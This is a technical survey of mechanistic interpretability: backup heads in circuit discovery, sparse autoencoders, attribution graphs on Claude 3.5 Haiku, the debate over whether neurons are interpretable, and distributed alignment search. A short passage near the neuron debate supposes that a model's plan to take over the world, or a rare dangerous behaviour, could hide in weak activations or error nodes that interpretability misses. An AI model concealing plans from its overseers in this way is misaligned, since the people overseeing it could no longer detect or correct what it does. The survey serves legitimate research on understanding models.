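Primary and backup heads resemble the two inputs, A and B, of an OR gate. Denoising either one alone restores the behaviour, so denoising finds both. With an AND gate, denoising A alone does not restore the behaviour, because B still has its corrupted value.

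In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked out that, with noising, Edge Pruning keeps only one member of an OR, as ACDC does, and EAP finds neither. The starting values of Edge Pruning's masks determine which member it keeps.

One proposal is to run each search twice, once by noising and once by denoising, and compare the results. Edges found only by noising belong to AND gates, edges found only by denoising belong to OR gates, and edges found by both are additive. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the OR edges into a component came almost entirely from heads with the same role, as one would expect of backups, while AND edges usually came from heads with different roles. Removing a circuit found with both methods did more damage than removing an equally large circuit found by noising alone.

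The sorting is somewhat fragile because some additive edges will look like AND edges if the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising one. Chen and colleagues therefore keep the two circuits about the same size. They also concede that the combined circuits are no more faithful than ordinary ones, which makes sense because a circuit needs only one member of each OR to reproduce the behaviour.

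### Measuring the interaction

Real components aren't logic gates, but the same comparison works with continuous effects. Let *a* be the normal prompt, *a*′ the corrupted prompt and *M* a component or set of components. *Y*(*a*, *M*(*a*′)) is the logit difference when the network runs on *a* with *M* set to its values from *a*′. The natural indirect effect (NIE) is the effect of noising, and the pure indirect effect (PIE) is the effect of denoising:

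NIE = *Y*(*a*, *M*(*a*)) − *Y*(*a*, *M*(*a*′))

PIE = *Y*(*a*′, *M*(*a*)) − *Y*(*a*′, *M*(*a*′)).

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour et al., 2026) shows that NIE equals PIE plus an interaction term, which measures how much *M*'s effect depends on the state of the rest of the network. In the table above, the interaction is 0 − 1 = −1 for the OR, 1 − 0 = +1 for the AND, and zero for the additive pair. The backup heads in the IOI circuit have negative interactions, which is why noising gives them low scores.

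The direction of patching can greatly change the result. The two directions' rankings of attention heads in GPT-2 small had a correlation of 0.919 on IOI when the corrupted prompt only swapped the names. With three unrelated names the correlation fell to 0.509, and in GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. Similar prompts give similar rankings because the interaction shrinks when patching changes the activations less.

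Ranking by PIE instead doesn't solve the problem, because on IOI the PIE is close to zero for the Duplicate Token and Previous Token Heads, which matter only when other heads are active too. Separate scores also can't predict the effect of patching a group, because the joint effect includes a term for every pair, triple and larger subset of the group. In one test, ablating all 144 heads of GPT-2 small did less damage than ablating only the 26 in the IOI circuit.

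### Searching again after the primaries are gone

If researchers already know the primary heads, they can look for backups directly. Gong and colleagues measure how much ablating each remaining head changes the output, first with the primaries present and then with them removed, and rank heads by the increase. Ablating a backup has a larger effect once the primaries are gone, while ablating a useless head has little effect either way. They prove that measuring single components in the intact network can't always distinguish the two, because a completely dormant backup can look identical to a component that does nothing.

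On IOI, the method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. Removing other sets of three heads, which did similar damage, lowered the figure to about 40%, below chance. The method therefore picks out backups for particular heads, not just heads that respond to any damage, but it requires someone to identify the primary heads first.

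### Holding the backups still

*Slaying the Hydra* tries to do without that prior knowledge. It borrows an idea from actual causality, the branch of philosophy and computer science concerned with what caused a particular event. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hits the bottle, the bottle survives unless Suzy throws, so her throw counts as a cause again. The fact held fixed is called a witness.

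In a network, the witnesses are components downstream of *M*. The method pins each of them to the value it takes on the prompt the run started from, so that it can't react to the patch. With a set of witnesses *W*, the two effects become

NIE = *Y*(*a*, *M*(*a*), *W*(*a*)) − *Y*(*a*, *M*(*a*′), *W*(*a*))

PIE = *Y*(*a*′, *M*(*a*), *W*(*a*′)) − *Y*(*a*′, *M*(*a*′), *W*(*a*′)).

In the IOI circuit, the ordinary NIE is 0.74 for the backup heads and 0.14 for the primary Name Movers, so the backups look about five times as important. When witnesses are included, the primary heads score 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

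Pinning can block a component's real influence along with the repair. For instance, the S-Inhibition Heads work by steering the Name Movers, so their effect largely disappears if the Name Movers are among the witnesses. Since the right witnesses are usually unknown, *Slaying the Hydra* averages the effect over many choices of *M* and *W* to get the witness-integrated set effect. Patching whole sets also helps by itself, because when a set contains both a primary and its backup, neither can compensate for the other.

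There are far too many sets to try them all, so a method called JuntaLearner learns which ones to score:

1. Give every attention head a number that controls how likely it is to be chosen. All the numbers start at zero.
2. Add random noise to the numbers and take the *k* highest heads as a set. Draw several sets this way.
3. Patch each set, with or without pinned witnesses, and measure the effect, usually the NIE.
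4. Adjust the numbers so that sets with large effects become more likely.
5. Once the leading heads stop changing, or the allotted steps run out, reduce *k* and continue.

In GPT-2 small, the set size *k* decreases from 20 to 1. Large sets reveal the joint effects of heads, and smaller sets help show which heads were responsible. The final ranking is based on how strongly training pushed each head's number up as *k* decreased, and the user can choose how many of the top heads to include in the circuit.

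### How well it works

A faithfulness score doesn't reveal whether the network needs the circuit, since backups elsewhere might replace it. *Slaying the Hydra* therefore adds two scores. "Kill" is the damage from patching the circuit itself, as a share of the damage from patching every head:

kill = (*Y* normally − *Y* with the circuit patched) / (*Y* normally − *Y* with all heads patched).

"Net" is the kill score, capped at 1, minus the circuit's average kill score on the model's other tasks, with negative values counted as zero. A circuit made of heads that all the model's tasks depend on has a high kill score but a low net score.

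The tests covered five tasks (IOI, subject–verb agreement, two-digit addition, repeated word sequences and tracking which object is in which box) in three models (GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B). The table gives averages over the 15 combinations of model and task, with extra weight on small circuits. For the patching and gradient methods, it shows the versions that rank heads by signed effect. Matryoshka Attribution is another trained method, which patches everything outside the circuit during training.

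| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task and score | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching, one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| EAP | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

The net scores help identify methods that pick the same heads whatever the task. EAP-IG tended to do this on Qwen3, so its net scores were negative on three of the five tasks, even though its kill scores matched those of the best methods on four.

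However, with one setting per model, JuntaLearner barely beats patching heads one at a time, the approach it was meant to improve on. The tuned version does better, but its scores are probably somewhat inflated, because the result for each combination is the best of between 24 and 76 settings, selected on the same scores the table reports.

The witnesses also contribute less than the IOI example suggests. The standard settings for all three models pin no witnesses. In a statistical analysis of 572 training runs, pinning every eligible witness lowered all three scores on GPT-2 small and Llama, while on Qwen3 it raised the net score and lowered the other two. Starting with large sets and shrinking them did better than using single heads throughout on every model and score, but each of these differences was smaller than its margin of uncertainty.

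JuntaLearner's clearest advantage is speed on large models. Exact patching needs a run for every head on every pair of prompts, while the computation JuntaLearner needs doesn't depend on the number of heads. On the slowest task in Llama, which has 1,024 heads, JuntaLearner took about 15 minutes, compared with 97 for exact patching. On the two smaller models, it was between two and eight times slower than exact patching.

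The main experiments rank only attention heads, so repair by MLP layers can happen without appearing in the circuit. McGrath and colleagues found this repair to be substantial. The ranking also doesn't show how the heads are connected or which heads back up which others. To find that out, researchers would still need something like the two-direction comparison or a second search with the primaries removed.

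## Choosing the variables: components, neurons or learned features

Researchers can say in a few words what most heads in the IOI circuit do, but only for that task. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Circuit Tracing* that large components play many unrelated roles across ordinary text, so a label that fits a head on one task may not fit it on another. MLP layers are even harder to label, because each one in GPT-2 small contains 3,072 neurons and the searches described so far treat the whole layer as a single node. If a circuit includes the fifth MLP layer, researchers learn little more than that something in that layer matters.

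One remedy is to make each neuron a node. A neuron in an MLP layer computes one number, its activation, from the residual stream, then multiplies a fixed vector by that number and adds the result back to the stream. But many neurons are what researchers call polysemantic, meaning they don't seem to stand for any one thing. The standard example is a neuron in an early image-recognition network that responds both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars.

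### Superposition

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several of them. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates it with two neurons that represent five concepts, including "dog", "apple" and "heart".

Suppose the five concepts are arrows of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle. Each arrow's two coordinates are the activations of the two neurons. We measure how strongly a concept is present by taking the dot product of the current activations with that concept's arrow. If only "dog" is present, the result is 1 for "dog", about 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two, so a cut-off of 0.5 gives the right answer. But if "dog" and "heart" are present together, with "apple" between them on the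 circle, "dog" and "heart" score only 0.19 each while "apple" scores 0.62, so the same cut-off detects only "apple", which is absent.

Mistakes like this do little harm if the concepts rarely occur together. A network can therefore use superposition when its concepts are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most text. If networks work this way, a single neuron represents an arbitrary mixture of concepts, and the meaningful units are particular combinations of many neurons' activations. Researchers call these combinations directions, or features.

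### Learning the features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train to find such directions. It takes an activation vector *x* and computes a much longer list of feature activations,

*f* = ReLU(*W*(*x* − *b*₁) + *b*₂),

where *W*, *b*₁ and *b*₂ are learned and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. It then tries to rebuild *x* as a weighted sum of fixed vectors, one per feature, with *f* as the weights. Training penalises both inaccurate reconstruction and too much feature activity, so the autoencoder learns to describe each activation with only a few features. Researchers work out what a feature stands for by reading passages that activate it.

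An SAE describes what an activation contains, but not how the next MLP layer transforms it. A transcoder also has a sparse hidden layer, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, so its features can stand in for the layer's computation.

### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues extended gradient-based circuit search to SAE features and called the results sparse feature circuits. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the test they used, which covers subject–verb agreement with pairs such as "The parents" → "are" and "The parent" → "is". Some sentences put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like" → "does". For each of four sentence patterns, the search uses 300 pairs and the evaluation uses 40 others.

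Each node is one feature at one word position. If *v*(*x*) is the feature's activation on the normal prompt and *v*(*x*′) its activation on the other prompt, the node's score is

(*v*(*x*) − *v*(*x*′)) × the average slope of *m* between the two values,

where *m* is the logit difference. This is integrated gradients again, applied to activations inside the network instead of to the prompt. The circuit consists of the highest-scoring nodes, and researchers test it by mean-ablating all the others.

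An SAE never reconstructs an activation perfectly, so researchers add the remainder as an extra node, called an error term. Dropping it would make the network perform worse for reasons unrelated to the task, but keeping it may make the circuit depend on something nobody can interpret. Marks and colleagues include an error term in the circuit when its score is high enough.

### Attribution graphs

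In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic published a more ambitious method based on transcoders. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model.

They use a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and all later ones. The predicted MLP output at layer *l* is therefore a sum over the features of every layer up to *l*:

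*ŷ*(*l*) = Σ *W*(*k* → *l*) *a*(*k*), for *k* = 1 to *l*,

where *a*(*k*) holds the activations of the features at layer *k*. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which an average of 235 are active at each token.

Replacing the MLP layers with these predictions gives a replacement model. Its errors build up from layer to layer, so each prompt gets its own corrected version, called the local replacement model. This version adds error nodes, which correct the transcoder's errors on that prompt. It also freezes the attention patterns (how much each head attends to each word) and the amounts by which LayerNorm divides the stream at their values in the original model. The local replacement model matches the original output on that prompt exactly by construction, so the match doesn't show that the two models work the same way inside.

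Freezing makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. With fixed attention patterns, heads only move vectors around and add them up. The frozen LayerNorms only rescale, and the transcoder features have taken over from the MLPs. The edge from a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* is then simply

*A*(*s* → *t*) = *aₛ* · *w*(*s* → *t*),

where *aₛ* is the source's activation and *w* is a weight the team can compute with a backward pass. A feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges. For instance, a "Texas" feature might receive 2.0 from a "Dallas" feature, 0.6 from a "state" feature and −0.1 from an error node, a total of 2.5. If this exceeds the feature's threshold, the feature becomes active.

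The arithmetic in an attribution graph is exact for the local replacement model, unlike EAP's estimates. The uncertainty is in how closely the replacement model resembles the original.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. The team takes the absolute values of the edges and scales them so that those entering each node sum to 1. If *A* is the resulting matrix, *A*² gives the strength of all two-step paths, *A*³ of all three-step paths, and so on. The total influence of every node on every other is

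*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*,

where *I* is the identity matrix. Pruning removes nodes and edges with little influence on the output. With the default settings, it typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. Researchers then group features with similar roles into "supernodes" by hand, because none of the automatic methods they tried was good enough.

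### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this by inferring that Dallas is in Texas and then retrieving the capital of Texas, or by using a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

The attribution graph includes a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features to "say Austin" features, which promote the word "Austin". A second path runs from "capital" features through a group labelled "say a capital" to the same "say Austin" features. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model does take the two steps, although it also uses a shortcut.

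They tested this by intervening in the original model. When they set the "Dallas" features to a negative multiple of their normal activation, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made the model give answers that weren't capitals.

The most convincing test replaced the intermediate step. The team found the model's "California" features by running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not explain that answer. Some other swaps needed a stronger intervention, especially when the new features did not represent a US state.

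Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions, which makes the agreement more impressive. But these tests are fairly easy to pass. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features, checked only the direction of the effect, and chose the range of layers where the effect was largest. They also froze the attention patterns. The intervention method guarantees that some effects on nearby features agree with the graph, so Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's answer.

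### How often attribution graphs work

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they present are among these successes, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Without error nodes or frozen attention, the replacement model predicted the same next token as the original about 50% of the time. This figure is for an 18-layer research model, not Haiku. The test was fairly hard, because the team used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

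Other tests compared the graph's predictions with interventions. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. When the team made the same change to the local replacement model and the original model, the effects were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction). The differences grew substantially over later layers, so longer chains in a graph are less reliable.

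The biggest gap in these graphs is that they don't explain attention patterns. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to the later one, but not why a head attended to the earlier one, which is the key step. Such a graph would also miss the central step of the IOI circuit, where the S-Inhibition Heads change where the Name Movers attend. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs. This search is harder because attention depends on pairs of features, one at the attending word and one at the word it attends to.

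Error nodes can also hide important parts of the computation. When Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team couldn't trace where the refusal came from. The graphs also leave out inactive features. In Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why the model answered a question, a researcher may need to know why the "can't answer" features stayed off.

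Each graph covers only one prompt. The transcoder's weights provide connections that are the same for every prompt, but many of these link features that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues could interpret these connections for two-digit addition, where they considered only features active on those sums, but found them hard to understand in general.

Features can also be narrower than the concepts researchers have in mind. The team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" but found no feature active on all of them. Larger transcoders produced even more specialised features.

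### The case for neurons

All these methods assume that neurons are too tangled to use directly. Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons put neurons at an unfair disadvantage. Many used an MLP layer's output, where the neurons' contributions have already been added together. The individual coordinates of that output have no special role, whereas individual neurons do, because the layer applies its nonlinear step to each one separately. On the subject–verb task in Llama 3.1 8B, circuits built from neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from MLP outputs.

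SAE features still did somewhat better than neurons until the team replaced integrated gradients with a method called RelP. RelP calculates slopes while treating the network's nonlinear steps as fixed at their values for the current prompt, much as attribution graphs do. It needs one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients in these tests. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, which matched the SAE features. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a shared set of tests, likewise showed no advantage for SAE features over a network's raw dimensions.

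This contradicts an earlier result from Ameisen and colleagues, in which transcoders clearly outperformed neurons. But in that comparison, they simply zeroed the weakly active neurons. Arora and colleagues point out that the team had not reported gradient-based tracing with neurons as nodes.

Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas example in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Their search returned 257 neurons, and they picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in a different model. Changing the activations of any group except "state" altered the model's top answer, and suppressing "Texas" made the model name other states' capitals. Changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions. The match is striking, but the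 researchers chose the neurons by hand and already knew which groups to look for.

In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* made the much broader claim that the evidence for superposition was misread. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped establish the older view. Cammarata argues that the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes, and that other neurons start with one meaning and develop related ones. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself".

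Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron's positive and negative activations count separately. Cammarata calls the audits behind these estimates preliminary and says the figures depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one thing.

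A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had judged only 1.7% of neurons interpretable. thezvi warns in *I Can See Everything* that the jump from 1.7% to 90% doesn't compare like with like. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a somewhat fairer comparison, in which Cammarata re-examined 500 random neurons from GPT-2 XL, the model used in 2023, and judged that about 70% had one main meaning. Since the network had not changed, this suggests that much of the improvement came from better tools or a looser standard.

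The follow-up *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether descriptions of neurons could predict their behaviour. AI agents wrote the descriptions for neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given a description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description undid 73% of the recoverable damage caused by ablating the neuron.

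*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, an Anthropic study by Shone and Dunlap (November 2026), examines what neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "John" on prompts as different as one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This doesn't show that each neuron has one meaning, because a neuron could still contribute different concepts on different prompts, but it may be enough for a graph of a single prompt.

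Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, finds Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron too loose and considers several of the examples still polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. Nanda's more basic objection, Hindustan Times reports, is that understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee understanding all of it. For example, a neuron for pointed objects might, in combination with one for socks, be part of a plan to take over the world.

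Goodfire's evidence doesn't answer this objection. Tigges and colleagues found that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's average prediction error by only 2.9%. But a rare, dangerous behaviour could depend on those weak activations, and losing it would hardly change the average. Learned features have the same problem, because a plan could just as easily run through the error nodes.

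### What the choice does to the search

| Nodes | How many there are | Extra training | What remains hard to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | 156 in GPT-2 small | None | What each node does |
| Neurons | About 459,000 in Llama 3.1 8B | None | Weak activations; large groups of neurons |
| SAE features | Usually several times the length of the activation vector, at each place studied | One SAE per place | Error terms; the MLP steps between features |
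| Cross-layer transcoder features | Up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku | One very large transcoder | Error nodes; narrow features; attention |

Researchers can patch each node in a graph of 156 and measure the result, but with hundreds of thousands of nodes they have to use gradients to choose candidates, then test the few that score highly. The number of possible edges grows even faster than the number of nodes. Arora and colleagues had to keep only the top 1,000 neurons before scoring connections, which still left up to 500,000 possible edges per prompt.

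Neurons and features also make it easier to search without paired prompts. Arora and colleagues found compact neuron circuits by comparing each activation with zero, and attribution graphs need only a single prompt. Working without pairs removes one of the main practical obstacles to circuit discovery on ordinary text. The resulting circuits explain why the model gave its answer, but not why it preferred that answer to a particular alternative.

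When the variables are learned features, the discovered graph depends on how those features were trained. Two teams with different transcoders will search different graphs of the same model, and their explanations can differ in length. On one prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, transcoders trained separately for each layer gave a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, while a cross-layer transcoder collapsed the chain into features at the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it is less accurate if the original model builds up the concept step by step.

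Neurons avoid that problem, and for now they seem the better starting point for models without a ready-made transcoder. But they may become harder to manage as models grow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

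## Testing a proposed algorithm against the network

The searches described so far return a graph that researchers still have to interpret. The what-then-where strategy instead starts with a candidate algorithm and tests it against the network.

### When an algorithm matches a network

The test needs a translation, written τ (tau), from the network's activations to the values of the algorithm's variables. Let *x* be an input and *i* an intervention on the network. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every *x* and every *i* that has a translation,

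τ(network run on *x* with *i*) = algorithm run on τ(*x*) with τ(*i*).

We can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result into the algorithm's variables. We can also translate the input and the intervention first, then run the algorithm. Both procedures must give the same values. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, call this the fundamental rule of abstraction and show that several definitions in the literature are special cases of it. Interventions make the rule demanding, because many different algorithms give the same answers without them.

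### Swapping a variable between two inputs

Activations can take infinitely many values, so nobody can test every intervention. An interchange intervention uses only values that the network produces on some actual input.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the candidate algorithm first computes *S* = *a* + *b* and then outputs *S* + *c*. On the base input (1, 2, 3), *S* is 3 and the answer is 6. On the source input (4, 5, 1), *S* is 9 and the answer is 10. If we run the algorithm on the base input but set *S* to 9, it outputs 9 + 3 = 12.

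To make the same change in the network, we patch the activations that supposedly encode *S* from the source run into the base run. The network's answer tells us something about what we copied:

| Network's answer | What the copied activations seem to carry |
|---|---|
| 12 | *a* + *b*, as proposed |
| 6 | Nothing that affects the answer here |
| 10 | The whole answer, or the whole input |
| 7 | *b* + *c*, since 1 + (5 + 1) = 7 |

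The choice of source matters. If the source were (4, 5, 3), we would learn little from an answer of 12, because copying over the source's whole answer would also give 12.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. With *n* possible inputs and one variable,

IIA = (1/*n*²) Σ [network's answer after the swap = algorithm's answer after the swap],

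where the sum runs over every pair of base and source, and the bracket is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. If *a*, *b* and *c* are single digits, there are 1,000 inputs and a million pairs, so in practice researchers use a sample. An IIA of 100% means the algorithm correctly predicts the result of every swap tested. On a task with only two possible answers, an IIA of 50% may mean nothing.

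### Variables spread over several neurons

A low IIA doesn't refute the algorithm, because the researchers may have swapped the wrong activations. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that decides whether two statements *p* and *q* are both true. The inputs are 1 for true and 0 for false, and the network has two hidden neurons:

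*h*₁ = 0.94*p* − 0.34*q*

*h*₂ = 0.34*p* + 0.94*q*.

It answers "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is above 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1.

The candidate algorithm stores *p* in one variable and *q* in another, then checks whether both are true. Suppose we guess that *h*₁ encodes the first variable. With base (0, 1) and source (1, 1), the algorithm takes *p* from the source and *q* from the base, so it outputs "true". In the network, *h*₁ takes its source value, 0.60, and *h*₂ keeps its base value, 0.94. They add up to 1.54, so the network outputs "false". The algorithm and the network disagree on only this one of the 16 pairs, so the IIA is about 94%.

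The algorithm is right, but each neuron contains a mixture of *p* and *q*. The two hidden values are the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If we rotate them back, the first coordinate is exactly *p* and the second is *q*. Swapping the first coordinate and then restoring the rotation gives *h*₁ = 0.60 and *h*₂ = 1.28. The total is 1.88, so the network outputs "true", and its output now matches the algorithm's for all 16 pairs.

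In a real network nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so Geiger and colleagues train one. Their method, distributed alignment search (DAS), works as follows:

1. Choose an algorithm, a layer of the network, and the number of dimensions each variable may occupy.
2. Pick a base and a source, swap the variable in the algorithm, and record its answer as the target.
3. Run the network on both inputs and rotate the two sets of activations with a matrix *R*.
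4. Replace the coordinates assigned to the variable with the source's values, undo the rotation, and let the network finish.
5. Adjust *R* by gradient descent to bring the network's answer closer to the target, keeping the network's weights fixed.
6. Repeat with many pairs, then measure IIA.

If *M* has a 1 for each coordinate assigned to the variable and a 0 for the others, the new activations are

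*h*new = *R*⁻¹[(1 − *M*) *R h*base + *M R h*source].

The coordinates that keep their base values hold the other variables and a leftover part. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes this leftover part as activity that doesn't matter for the behaviour.

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that receives four objects and decides whether the first pair and the last pair are alike in matching or not matching. For example, A, A, B, B is true because both pairs match, and so is A, B, C, D because neither does. The candidate algorithm has one variable for each comparison. In the first hidden layer, DAS reached an IIA of 100% on its training data. A search that assigned each variable to a group of whole neurons reached only 60%.

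They also found that a perfect IIA can be misleading. A version of the language model BERT judged whether one sentence implies another when the two differ by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace that seemed to encode whether the first word implies the second, again with an IIA of 100%. But a second rotation divided this subspace almost perfectly into one part for each word. The network had stored the two words side by side, so swapping the subspace swapped both words and therefore the relation between them. In the network that compares objects, the subspace for the first comparison could not be split in this way, which is much better evidence that the network had computed the comparison itself.

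### Price tags in Alpaca

With DAS, someone still has to choose how many dimensions each variable gets. If there are 1,024 dimensions, a thorough search would mean training a separate rotation for every size from 1 to 1,024. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) removed this step with Boundless DAS, which learns the size together with the rotation. The entries of *M* start as values between 0 and 1, and the boundaries between variables gradually sharpen during training until each coordinate either belongs to a variable or doesn't.

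They applied it to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters that follows written instructions. The prompt gives a price range and an amount, and asks the model to say yes only if the amount falls within the range. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. Wu and colleagues proposed four algorithms, each of which would solve the task perfectly:

| Algorithm | Variable to look for | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
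|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the amount is above the lower limit | 0.90 | About 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | That check, and whether the amount is below the upper limit | 0.86 | About 0.50 |
| Midpoint distance | The midpoint of the range | 0.70 | About 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | The two limits, stored together | 0.72 | About 0.60 |

For example, suppose the base asks whether $1 is between $2 and $6, and the source asks whether $9 is between $3 and $8. Both answers are no. If we replace the result of the base's lower-limit check with the source's, both checks pass and the algorithm answers yes. Copying the source's answer into the network could not produce this result.

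The first two algorithms are compatible, since the first leaves the upper-limit check inside the final step. The evidence for them is fairly good, because the relevant activations were concentrated at particular words and layers, and each variable needed only 5–10% of the dimensions. However, each score in the table is the best across many positions, seven layers and three training runs, so it is somewhat inflated. The two lower-scoring algorithms also did better than a random rotation, so a wrong explanation can still have a moderately high IIA.

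The tests on new prompts are more convincing. In one, Wu and colleagues trained the rotation for the left-boundary algorithm only on the range $5.49 to $8.49, then tested it on $2.51 to $5.51. IIA was 0.94 on the first range and 0.95 on the second. They also tested the two-boundary algorithm with irrelevant text before the instructions, and with "True" and "False" as the answers instead of "yes" and "no". IIA was 0.83 in both cases, close to the original 0.86. All of these tests used the same kind of question about prices, so they don't show whether Alpaca compares other numbers in the same way.

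As a control, the team ran the method on a model with the same design but random weights, which could not do the task. IIA still reached 69% in places, though always giving the most common answer would have scored 66%. The method could even find a subspace that made the random model output "dog" and "give". But IIA fell to 0% on the new prompts, which revealed a false match that might not have been clear from the original score alone.

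### Can a swap work through an unused pathway?

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) argues that a swap can change the network's answer as predicted even if the network does not normally use the swapped activations to carry the variable. The swap may instead activate a pathway that is dormant on ordinary inputs.

Their toy example has three hidden units and simply copies a number *x* to the output. On any input, the units hold (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is

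0 × *h*₁ + 2 × *h*₂ + 1 × *h*₃ = *x*.

Only the third unit contributes to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect it but is always zero.

Suppose DAS picks the direction halfway between the first two units, (1, 1, 0)/√2. We swap along this direction from a source where *x* is 5 into a base where *x* is 1. The base activations (1, 0, 1) become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 0 + 4 + 1 = 5. This matches the source's output, even though the third unit is still 1. Along this direction, the two inputs differ only in the first unit, but the swap changes the output through the second unit, which the network never uses without a swap.

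Makelov and colleagues report a similar case in GPT-2 small. On IOI, DAS found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the positions of the names, although that layer contributes very little to the known circuit. They expect such directions to be common in MLP layers, which have many more neurons than outputs. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 small maps 3,072 activations to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations don't affect its output. They also found another direction for the same positions that passed further checks of its role in the circuit. They consider swaps in the residual stream less prone to the problem.

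To detect a dormant pathway, researchers remove the part of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore, then swap activations along what remains. If the effect mostly disappears, they call the original result an illusion.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that good explanations also fail this test. In the toy network, everyone agrees that the third unit is the right place to look, and swapping it changes the output from 1 to 5. But the third unit's direction has a component that the output weights ignore. With that component removed, the swap raises the output only to 1.8, so the test counts the third unit as an illusion too.

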